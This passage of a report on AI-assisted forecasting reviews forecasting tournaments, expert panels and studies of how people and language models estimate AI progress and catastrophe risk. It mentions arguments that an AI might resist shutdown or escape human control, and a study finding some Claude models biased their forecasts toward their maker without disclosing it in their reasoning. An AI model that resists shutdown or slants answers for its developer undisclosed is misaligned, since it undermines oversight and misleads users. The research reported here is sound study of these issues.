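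*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents on 375 Polymarket questions. Three agents running on the same model received up to 30 documents per question. In the main version, all three saw the half of the documents that seemed most relevant, and each saw a separate share of the rest. They then read each other's forecasts and reasons and revised their own forecasts. The final forecast had a Brier score of 0.178, compared with 0.193 when all three saw everything. When the agents exchanged numbers without reasons, the score was 0.211, worse than the 0.201 of a single agent that simply answered the question.

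It makes sense that giving reasons matters, because a colleague who sees only "70%" can't tell which fact produced it. The benefit of splitting the evidence is less certain. When Li and colleagues ran the main version three times, it averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so most of its lead over shared evidence may have been luck. The main settings also beat every alternative in every comparison on the same questions, as one would expect if the researchers had chosen the settings using those questions.

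Groups also struggle when evidence is split among their members, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 138 groups of three that had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others did not, and each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so only a group that pooled its facts could identify the right one. Some groups had a language model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged hasty agreement. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not reveal the answer.

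All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without the model and 56.5% of groups with it, whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, up from 1.7 without it. Part of the improvement may have come from more agreement, because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous. Groups with the model were much more likely to agree on a candidate, right or wrong.

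This is still the most encouraging result for groups that want AI help without all adopting an AI's opinion. The assistant brought out private information and added none of its own errors about the candidates. But the method requires a live discussion of at least five minutes per decision, which is too slow for a team with hundreds of questions, and nobody appears to have tried it on forecasts.

A developer could also give different users different advice. In simulations based on their experiments, Fügener and colleagues found that groups of people with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it, and that personalised advice worked well for both individuals and groups. Personalising advice matters most in large crowds, where nearly all the error left after averaging is shared. But it may mean withholding a good answer from some users, who would reasonably object.

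### Correcting for shared information afterwards

Sometimes the AI has already influenced the forecasts, and nobody recorded the earlier ones. A plain average then gives too much weight to the shared source and too little to what people know privately, as Palley and Satopää (2023) explain in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) proposed a correction that requires each forecaster to also guess the average of everyone else's forecasts.

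Suppose everyone has seen an AI forecast s, and each person gives weight w to their own private evidence and the rest to the AI. In a large crowd the quirks of individual evidence cancel out, so the average forecast is

F = (1 − w)s + wT

where T is the forecast that all the private evidence would support if someone could pool it. Each person also guesses what the others will say. She knows the AI's forecast but not the others' evidence, and her best estimate of where that evidence points is her own forecast. The average guess is therefore

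G = (1 − w)s + wF

Subtracting one equation from the other gives F − G = w(T − F), or

T = F + (F − G)/w

Nobody outside the group knows w, but it can't be more than 1, so T lies at least as far beyond F as F lies beyond G. The cautious version of the method therefore moves the average forecast away from G by the distance between G and F. If the AI says 50%, the private evidence supports 70% (T) and everyone weighs the two equally, the average forecast (F) is 60% and the average guess (G) is 55%. The cautious correction gives 65%, which recovers half of the 10 points by which the AI had lowered the average forecast.

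Giving one extra answer per question takes little time, but it is hard to do well. Forecasters have to know that their colleagues consulted the same AI and judge how far it swayed them. If each analyst thinks she is the only one using it, she may expect the others' forecasts to be close to her own. G then equals F, and the correction does nothing. In small teams, the correction can instead go too far. A good AI forecast may be more informative than the private clues of five analysts combined, and a full correction would discard it.

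In experiments with biased coins, Palley and Soll found that the cautious version helped most when the true probability was near 50% and less when it was near 0 or 100%, as it is for many real forecasting questions. The cautious version can also produce impossible forecasts. For example, an average forecast of 97% and an average guess of 92% give a corrected forecast of 102%. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a stronger correction for one-off questions on which nobody has a track record.

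No published study appears to have tested any of these corrections on people who had consulted an AI assistant. An ordinary forecasting tournament could easily add such a test. If forecasters recorded a probability both before and after seeing the AI's, the organisers could compare the corrected forecasts with the unaided ones to check whether the correction recovers the crowd's private information.

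## How well people and AI systems have forecast AI itself

Testing forecasters, with or without AI assistants, requires questions that resolve, but many of the most important questions about AI won't resolve for decades, and nobody could be rewarded for correctly forecasting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback comes slowly and nearer events that could stand in for the distant outcome are hard to find. Still, forecasters have built up a record on AI since 2022. The largest tournament closed on October 31 of that year, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so it records what people thought before they could consult it.

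### Four months of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related dangers. Participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, prizes rewarded good written arguments. For dates after 2030, the institute also used reciprocal scoring, which gives participants higher scores for accurately predicting the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters.

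The table gives each group's median forecast. For the AI questions, the experts are the 29 or 30 AI specialists who answered.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Any cause leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 1% | 6% |

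AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times higher than superforecasters did. The sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. The worried side replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, that it might resist being shut down, and that it would need to succeed only once. The groups also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, which remained wide when both assumed human-level AI by 2070.

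Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when their forecasts won't soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. A more charitable explanation for the difference between near and distant dates could be that these people expected danger only from far more capable systems, but that doesn't explain as well why they misjudged others' views.

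Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* blamed the format. Feedback could take more than a week to arrive, and one participant's teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Other AI specialists might have started closer to the superforecasters' view.

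The two groups disagreed about probabilities, but both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several dangers.

Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the sceptics, because people who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower risk estimates themselves. The median forecast of extinction from AI was 0.088% among the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure, and 0.24% among the best fifth of AI specialists, a group of only five people. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. The method also can't detect a mistake that everybody shares, because anyone who correctly predicts the mistaken consensus scores well.

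In a related survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds ("one in...") instead of percentages. One of the institute's researchers expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities. But even if the effect were a thousand times smaller for superforecasters, it would exceed the eightfold gap between the groups.

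### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

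Both groups also underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

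The four results weren't independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance could have been as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The superforecasters' view of AI looks poor on either assumption, but the experts might have been unlucky.

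They made the opposite error about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better forecasts about AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as much as specialist knowledge.

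Individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

A forecaster who assumes no change can score well for a long time. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Someone who correctly forecasts 2% receives a Brier penalty of 0.0004 in each year without the catastrophe, while someone who forecasts 0% receives none. After 49 such years, the better forecaster has the worse score. If the catastrophe happens in year 50, the total penalties are 0.98 and 1.00, and the better forecaster moves ahead. Three years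 of results can therefore show little about who forecasts rare disasters well.

Accuracy on the 38 questions also had no clear relationship with people's views on long-term risk. This is unsurprising, because the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. Some questions that resolve in 2030 may separate the groups better. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that by then the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board.

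Sempere adds that the choice of forecasters matters. His own group, Samotsvety, also has a good short-term record but expects more dramatic change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did. The view of AI that an organisation gets may therefore depend on which good forecasters it hires.

### A panel that forecasts AI every month

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that should continue until 2028. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Twenty of the industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

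The experts disagree widely. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. When asked about sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, the most optimistic quarter expected drugs discovered by AI to make up at least half, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less.

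Profession explains little of this disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance alone. The public usually expected less progress than the experts, who expected much less than the heads of AI companies.

The institute at first misread one of the panel's best-known numbers. It reported that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outdo any software engineer and develop new cancer cures on its own. The question had asked what share of panelists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. Someone who is certain that 23% will choose it gives the same answer as someone who is very unsure. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error.

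Only a few of the panel's forecasts have reached their deadlines, but AI has already passed several of the levels forecasters expected for the end of 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own, with events up to October. For its two benchmarks, the table below gives Todd's forecasts, which were higher than most other panelists'.

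| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

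The last three rows show a bias in any early count. We can learn by July that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but we can't learn that it was too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may be too high, but nobody will know until January. A tally made in October will therefore contain too many underestimates. This bias doesn't explain the low forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, which AI systems beat a year early.

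AI progress nearly reached another set of year-end forecasts even sooner, before the survey collecting them had closed. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the figure was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

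Panelists have revised their views as evidence arrived. The spring survey repeated a question from 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median forecast for when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, while the experts' is 2030.

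The two groups thus moved closer together over nine months of fast progress, after barely moving during four months of argument in 2022. New evidence is a plausible reason, but both groups could also have been following a change in general opinion or asking the same AI models. The published averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The panel also forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. In a report from February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched the superforecasters, but not that it had beaten them. Good Judgment notes that many who chose an early date thought the milestone would mean little. One panelist expected that if enough systems tried, one would beat the score by luck.

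### Forecasts about AI help in a laboratory

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people do practical work. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models. The main outcome was the share who completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus.

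In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results.

| Group (median forecast) | Success with internet only | Success with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
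| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists were furthest away. However, each group was so small that chance could explain the differences.

Much of the virologists' error came from overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual share, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. Their forecasts implied that AI would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, while the superforecasters' forecasts implied 8. The superforecasters were therefore much better at predicting how novices would do, but only slightly better at predicting how much AI would help.

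The trial split 153 people into two nearly equal groups, so the success rates of 6.6% and 5.2% correspond to five people in one group and four in the other. The trial found no sign that the models helped, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Did the forecasters learn or herd?

Before the results came out, the forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A major outbreak meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the trial's results and one another's forecasts, and 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and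 the range became much narrower.

The small fall in the median risk estimate looks like learning. Most people had expected AI to help novices more than it did, so it was sensible to lower their estimates after seeing the result.

The narrower range is harder to attribute to the trial's result. Before learning the result, the 15 people who had predicted it best still disagreed widely about the risk. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range. Disagreement about how much AI helps novices was therefore probably not the main reason people disagreed about the risk, and learning the result seems unlikely to explain most of the convergence. Seeing other people's estimates probably mattered too.

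The range could have shrunk because of herding, meaning that people moved toward others' forecasts simply because others had made them. It could also have shrunk because people learned. Someone who forecast 0.005% has reason to reconsider after seeing that most biosecurity experts are far higher, and people who rarely estimate such small probabilities might correct a careless answer. Or some of the 12 people who didn't return may have held extreme views, so that the range shrank without anyone changing their mind.

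The 2022 tournament is evidence against simple herding, since participants read one another's arguments for months and the two sides barely changed their views. However, they had no new result to react to, and many already had firm views about AI. Researchers could separate the effect of new results from that of herding by showing the trial's results to one randomly chosen group, other people's forecasts to another, and both to a third.

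The forecasters' predictions for a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, also clustered tightly. The median forecast was 7% success with language models, and the middle half ran from 6% to 7.5%, even though chance alone would typically move the result of a trial this size by about three percentage points and AI models were improving quickly. The forecasters all seem to have started from the same recent figure, which was based on four successful novices. If newer models help much more, nearly all the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

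### The Millennium Problem that had a 5% chance

Todd also concludes that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, while AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

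On November 19, 2026, Alexander called AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where normally reliable techniques seem to fail. He wrote that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated it every year. His example was their summer forecast of a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Problems, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On November 21, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

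The 5% forecast is consistent with the expert panel's estimate a year earlier of a 60% chance by 2040, which comes to about 6% a year if spread evenly. Both numbers made sense if progress in mathematics was going to be gradual. A forecaster may also have allowed for slow verification, since formal acceptance of a solution can take years. Still, a 5% forecast for an event that happens receives a Brier penalty of 0.90, close to the maximum of 1.

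Forecasters may have gone wrong partly because they underestimated the resources going into AI. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, compares the 2022 tournament's forecasts with estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. Spending that grows by 10% a year takes more than seven years to double, compared with about a year and a half at 60%. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that two influential formal models, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, also underestimated yearly growth in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently programs use it.

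Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. When AI improves at a steady proportional rate, a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise quickly. He thinks his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes in late 2025.

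### Why some see no special failure

Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't agree that there is a problem. Events that good forecasters give a 5% chance will still happen about one time in 20, and people remember the surprises. The misses on AI are also not fully independent, because one burst of progress can overturn many forecasts at once. But this defence is weaker if forecasts keep erring in the same direction after forecasters have had time to adjust.

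Not all earlier forecasts were too cautious either. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander) credits 352 AI scientists whom Katja Grace surveyed in 2016 with predicting the AI revolution. Some forecasters have expected too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed a scenario that described very rapid progress toward superhuman AI. They found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

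Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that influential forecasts overestimate what AI can do in real work. Estimates based on METR's benchmark put the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success at 33 times the length OpenAI measured in its own research work, and 41 times the length Google measured. Real projects are messier than test problems, with unclear goals and missing context. The laboratory trial is consistent with this argument, and so is the absence of large effects on output or employment so far, which Todd agrees most forecasters were right to expect.

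Naam and Todd could both be right, because they measure different things. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI on tasks with checkable answers, including benchmark questions and mathematical proofs. They have been more accurate, or have overestimated AI, on how much it changes work that depends on people, equipment and organisations. The Riemann proof and the hundreds of other open problems Todd mentions show that the underestimates aren't confined to artificial tests, but a computer can verify a proof, which isn't true of most important achievements.

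The people who foresaw AI's technical progress may not be the best guides to its other effects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) writes that some forecasters did well by extending trends on charts, even when the results sounded like science fiction. But in one well-known set of predictions for 2026, the technical forecasts mostly held up while those about politics and culture mostly failed. Nardo expects politics and the economy to increasingly influence how AI develops, which would make a good record of forecasting benchmark results less useful for choosing which forecasters to trust.

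## Whether AI assistants would improve collective judgment about AI risk

Forecasters have mostly underestimated technical progress in AI, and in the 2022 persuasion tournament, the worried and sceptical camps disagreed nearly as much after months of argument as they had before. An AI assistant might help with both problems. It might also bring the camps together without making anyone more accurate, and on questions about catastrophe, it might take decades for anyone to notice.

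### What an assistant could add

The most obvious advantage of AI assistants is that they can forecast many questions and update their answers often. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) announced the September 2026 launch of a public dashboard on which several leading models forecast the chance of various disasters. According to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models do their own web research and update their forecasts every week. They cover biological and cyber risks, among others, at several time horizons and levels of severity. No panel of experts would answer that many questions every week. An assistant could also track nearer-term indicators, such as benchmark scores and security incidents, and alert forecasters when a number they rely on is out of date.

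An assistant can also check whether a person's forecasts are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will surpass people at most work by 2050, a 40% chance that it then escapes human control, and a 30% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it escapes. Multiplying these gives 6%. If she puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1%, she is contradicting herself. The assistant can point this out in seconds, but it can't determine from the arithmetic alone which of the four numbers she should change.

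Linked questions like these can also show where people disagree. *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's chain of questions, filling in your own probabilities and seeing what forecast results. It notes that the Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional questions to find which developments matter most to each camp on AI risk. An assistant could draft such chains for experts to correct, which is easier than writing them from scratch.

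An AI assistant could also explain each camp's arguments to the other without the long waits for replies that tournament participants complained about. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides some encouraging evidence. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans for their views on 65 policy proposals, 34 of them about how AI chatbots should behave. Most participants then discussed the proposals with one of six models, while a control group chatted about travel. The researchers compared the results with those of earlier events at which citizens had studied balanced materials, questioned experts and debated the same proposals.

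Talking to a model about the proposals tended to move opinion in the same direction as those events had, but there is no sign that it made people's opinions more alike. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions on the chatbot proposals rose by 0.10, whereas the citizens' debates had reduced it by 0.13. The rise was not clearly different from the control group's (p = 0.07), so the conversations may have had no effect on the spread. These people were discussing policies, so the result may not apply to forecasters, who can ask a model for a probability and simply move toward it.

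### Current models put the risk near 10%

Developers train models on public text, which includes expert survey results and decades of argument about AI risk. A model's estimate may therefore summarize what people have already written. If experts treat it as a new opinion, they will count the same evidence twice.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI researchers had answered the same question in a 2023 survey.

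| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number answering | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which makes the models look a little more alike than single answers would. The published reliability figures imply that single answers would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still a quarter of the researchers'.

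If every researcher in the table moved halfway to an assistant's estimate of 10%, their mean would fall from 16.2% to 13.1%, their median would rise from 5% to 7.5%, and the standard deviation would halve. Whether the assistant made the group more or less worried would depend on the choice of mean or median.

About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo them. The models also agreed on the most likely cause, which was loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and almost never malicious use or failures within organisations. Someone who asks several assistants what to worry about will probably get the same answer from each.

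The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which are usually more capable. Longer reasoning hardly changed a model's best estimate, but it raised the top of its stated range by 2.7 points. Models released since March 2026 agree more closely than older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points instead of 5.5. Kauk says newer models may understand their own abilities better, but that shared training data or similar training methods would also explain the closer agreement.

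All 241 models received the same English prompt, so the study can't show how much the answers depend on wording. That matters because the public's estimates of extinction risk changed greatly when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. The question also has no deadline, whereas experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Their figures and the models' 10% therefore refer to different events over different periods.

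### Errors that nobody can correct

An assistant that echoes public debate about AI risk would be a problem because events are unlikely to expose the debate's mistakes soon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of existential risk from AI rest on no historical data and follow no standard method. Years without a disaster also give little evidence about who forecasts rare disasters well, as Sempere's example showed. If one assistant puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3% and another at 3%, reaching 2030 without one favours the first by a ratio of only 1.03 (99.7% to 97%).

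Simulated worlds can give researchers faster feedback on forecasts. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast later events. The researchers then ran the game forward and scored the answers. Across nine models, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, which is slightly worse than always answering 50%.

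The result most relevant to disasters comes from forecasts of the civilizations' treasuries. For each treasury, the model named a level that it gave only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, the treasury ended up below that level about half the time. If models make a similar mistake about AI, an assistant would make its users too complacent about severe outcomes, and it might take decades of real events to reveal this. A game with fixed rules and simple computer opponents can't show that models make this mistake about AI. It does show that a model can badly underestimate the chance of bad outcomes in the distant future, and that researchers can detect this when they can generate enough examples.

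### What would happen if we paused AI?

Policymakers need to know what effects their choices would have, which is harder to forecast than what will happen. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the task. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

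Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead readers about a policy's effects. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI by the end of 2026. The model put the chance of an AI-caused disaster costing over $1 billion at 62% if the pause passed and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that Congress would act so suddenly only after a major shock, which would also make a disaster likely. The higher figure therefore did not mean that the model expected the pause to cause disasters.

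An invented set of numbers reproduces these answers.

| | After a shock (2% chance) | Without a shock (98% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pause passes | 70% | 0.1% |
| Chance of disaster with the pause | 66% | 5% |
| Chance of disaster without the pause | 80% | 7.5% |

Here the pause passes 1.5% of the time. Disaster follows in 62% of cases with a pause and 8% of cases without one, as in the model's forecast. Yet the pause makes disaster less likely whether or not there is a shock, and imposing it in every case would cut the overall chance of disaster from about 9% to about 6%. A minister who saw only the 62% and 8% figures would conclude that the pause makes disaster more likely.

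AIRO may have the same problem. It asks models how risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, but a world with faster progress would probably differ in other ways too, such as more investment or a fiercer international race. Alexander suggests including many such factors in the forecast and changing only one. Ten yes/no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to work through but feasible for an AI. This method works only if the list includes the factors that matter.

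FutureSearch instead tells its system to imagine advising a particular person who is about to make a hard-to-reverse decision. The company says this suits grants but acknowledges that it has not fixed the pause example. It judges the method by reading the system's reasoning, which is weaker evidence than a record of correct forecasts.

AI can forecast causal effects well when experiments can measure them. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no web access, and the results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021 squared standard deviations, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035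 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with experts who had read the same plans. Still, the result suggests that an assistant could help predict the results of experiments researchers can run, such as a test of whether a safeguard stops novices from misusing a model. But researchers can't randomly assign a pause to some countries and not others. Freeciv offers a partial substitute, since researchers can load a saved game, change one civilization's government and compare the outcomes. Lee and colleagues have tried this, but they describe their work so far as a demonstration.

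### The adviser's maker has a stake in the answer

The companies that make AI assistants may gain or lose from what people believe about AI. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these interests affect the assistants' answers. In one test, a user said they might invest in a certain AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if it was a competitor. GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias against Google.

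A model could reasonably take that question to be partly about the company, so the researchers also showed models a tweet arguing that language models won't lead to AGI, with different companies tagged at the end. They then asked how likely any company was to reach AGI with language models. The tag should have made no difference, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when it named Anthropic, and they mostly didn't disclose its influence in their reasoning. Betley and colleagues note that the biases they found are often small. They developed many of their tests on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse relative to other models.

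Their method would miss a bias towards the AI industry as a whole, which matters for AI risk. It detects bias by changing the company's name and comparing the answers, but a model that favoured the whole industry would give the same biased answer each time.

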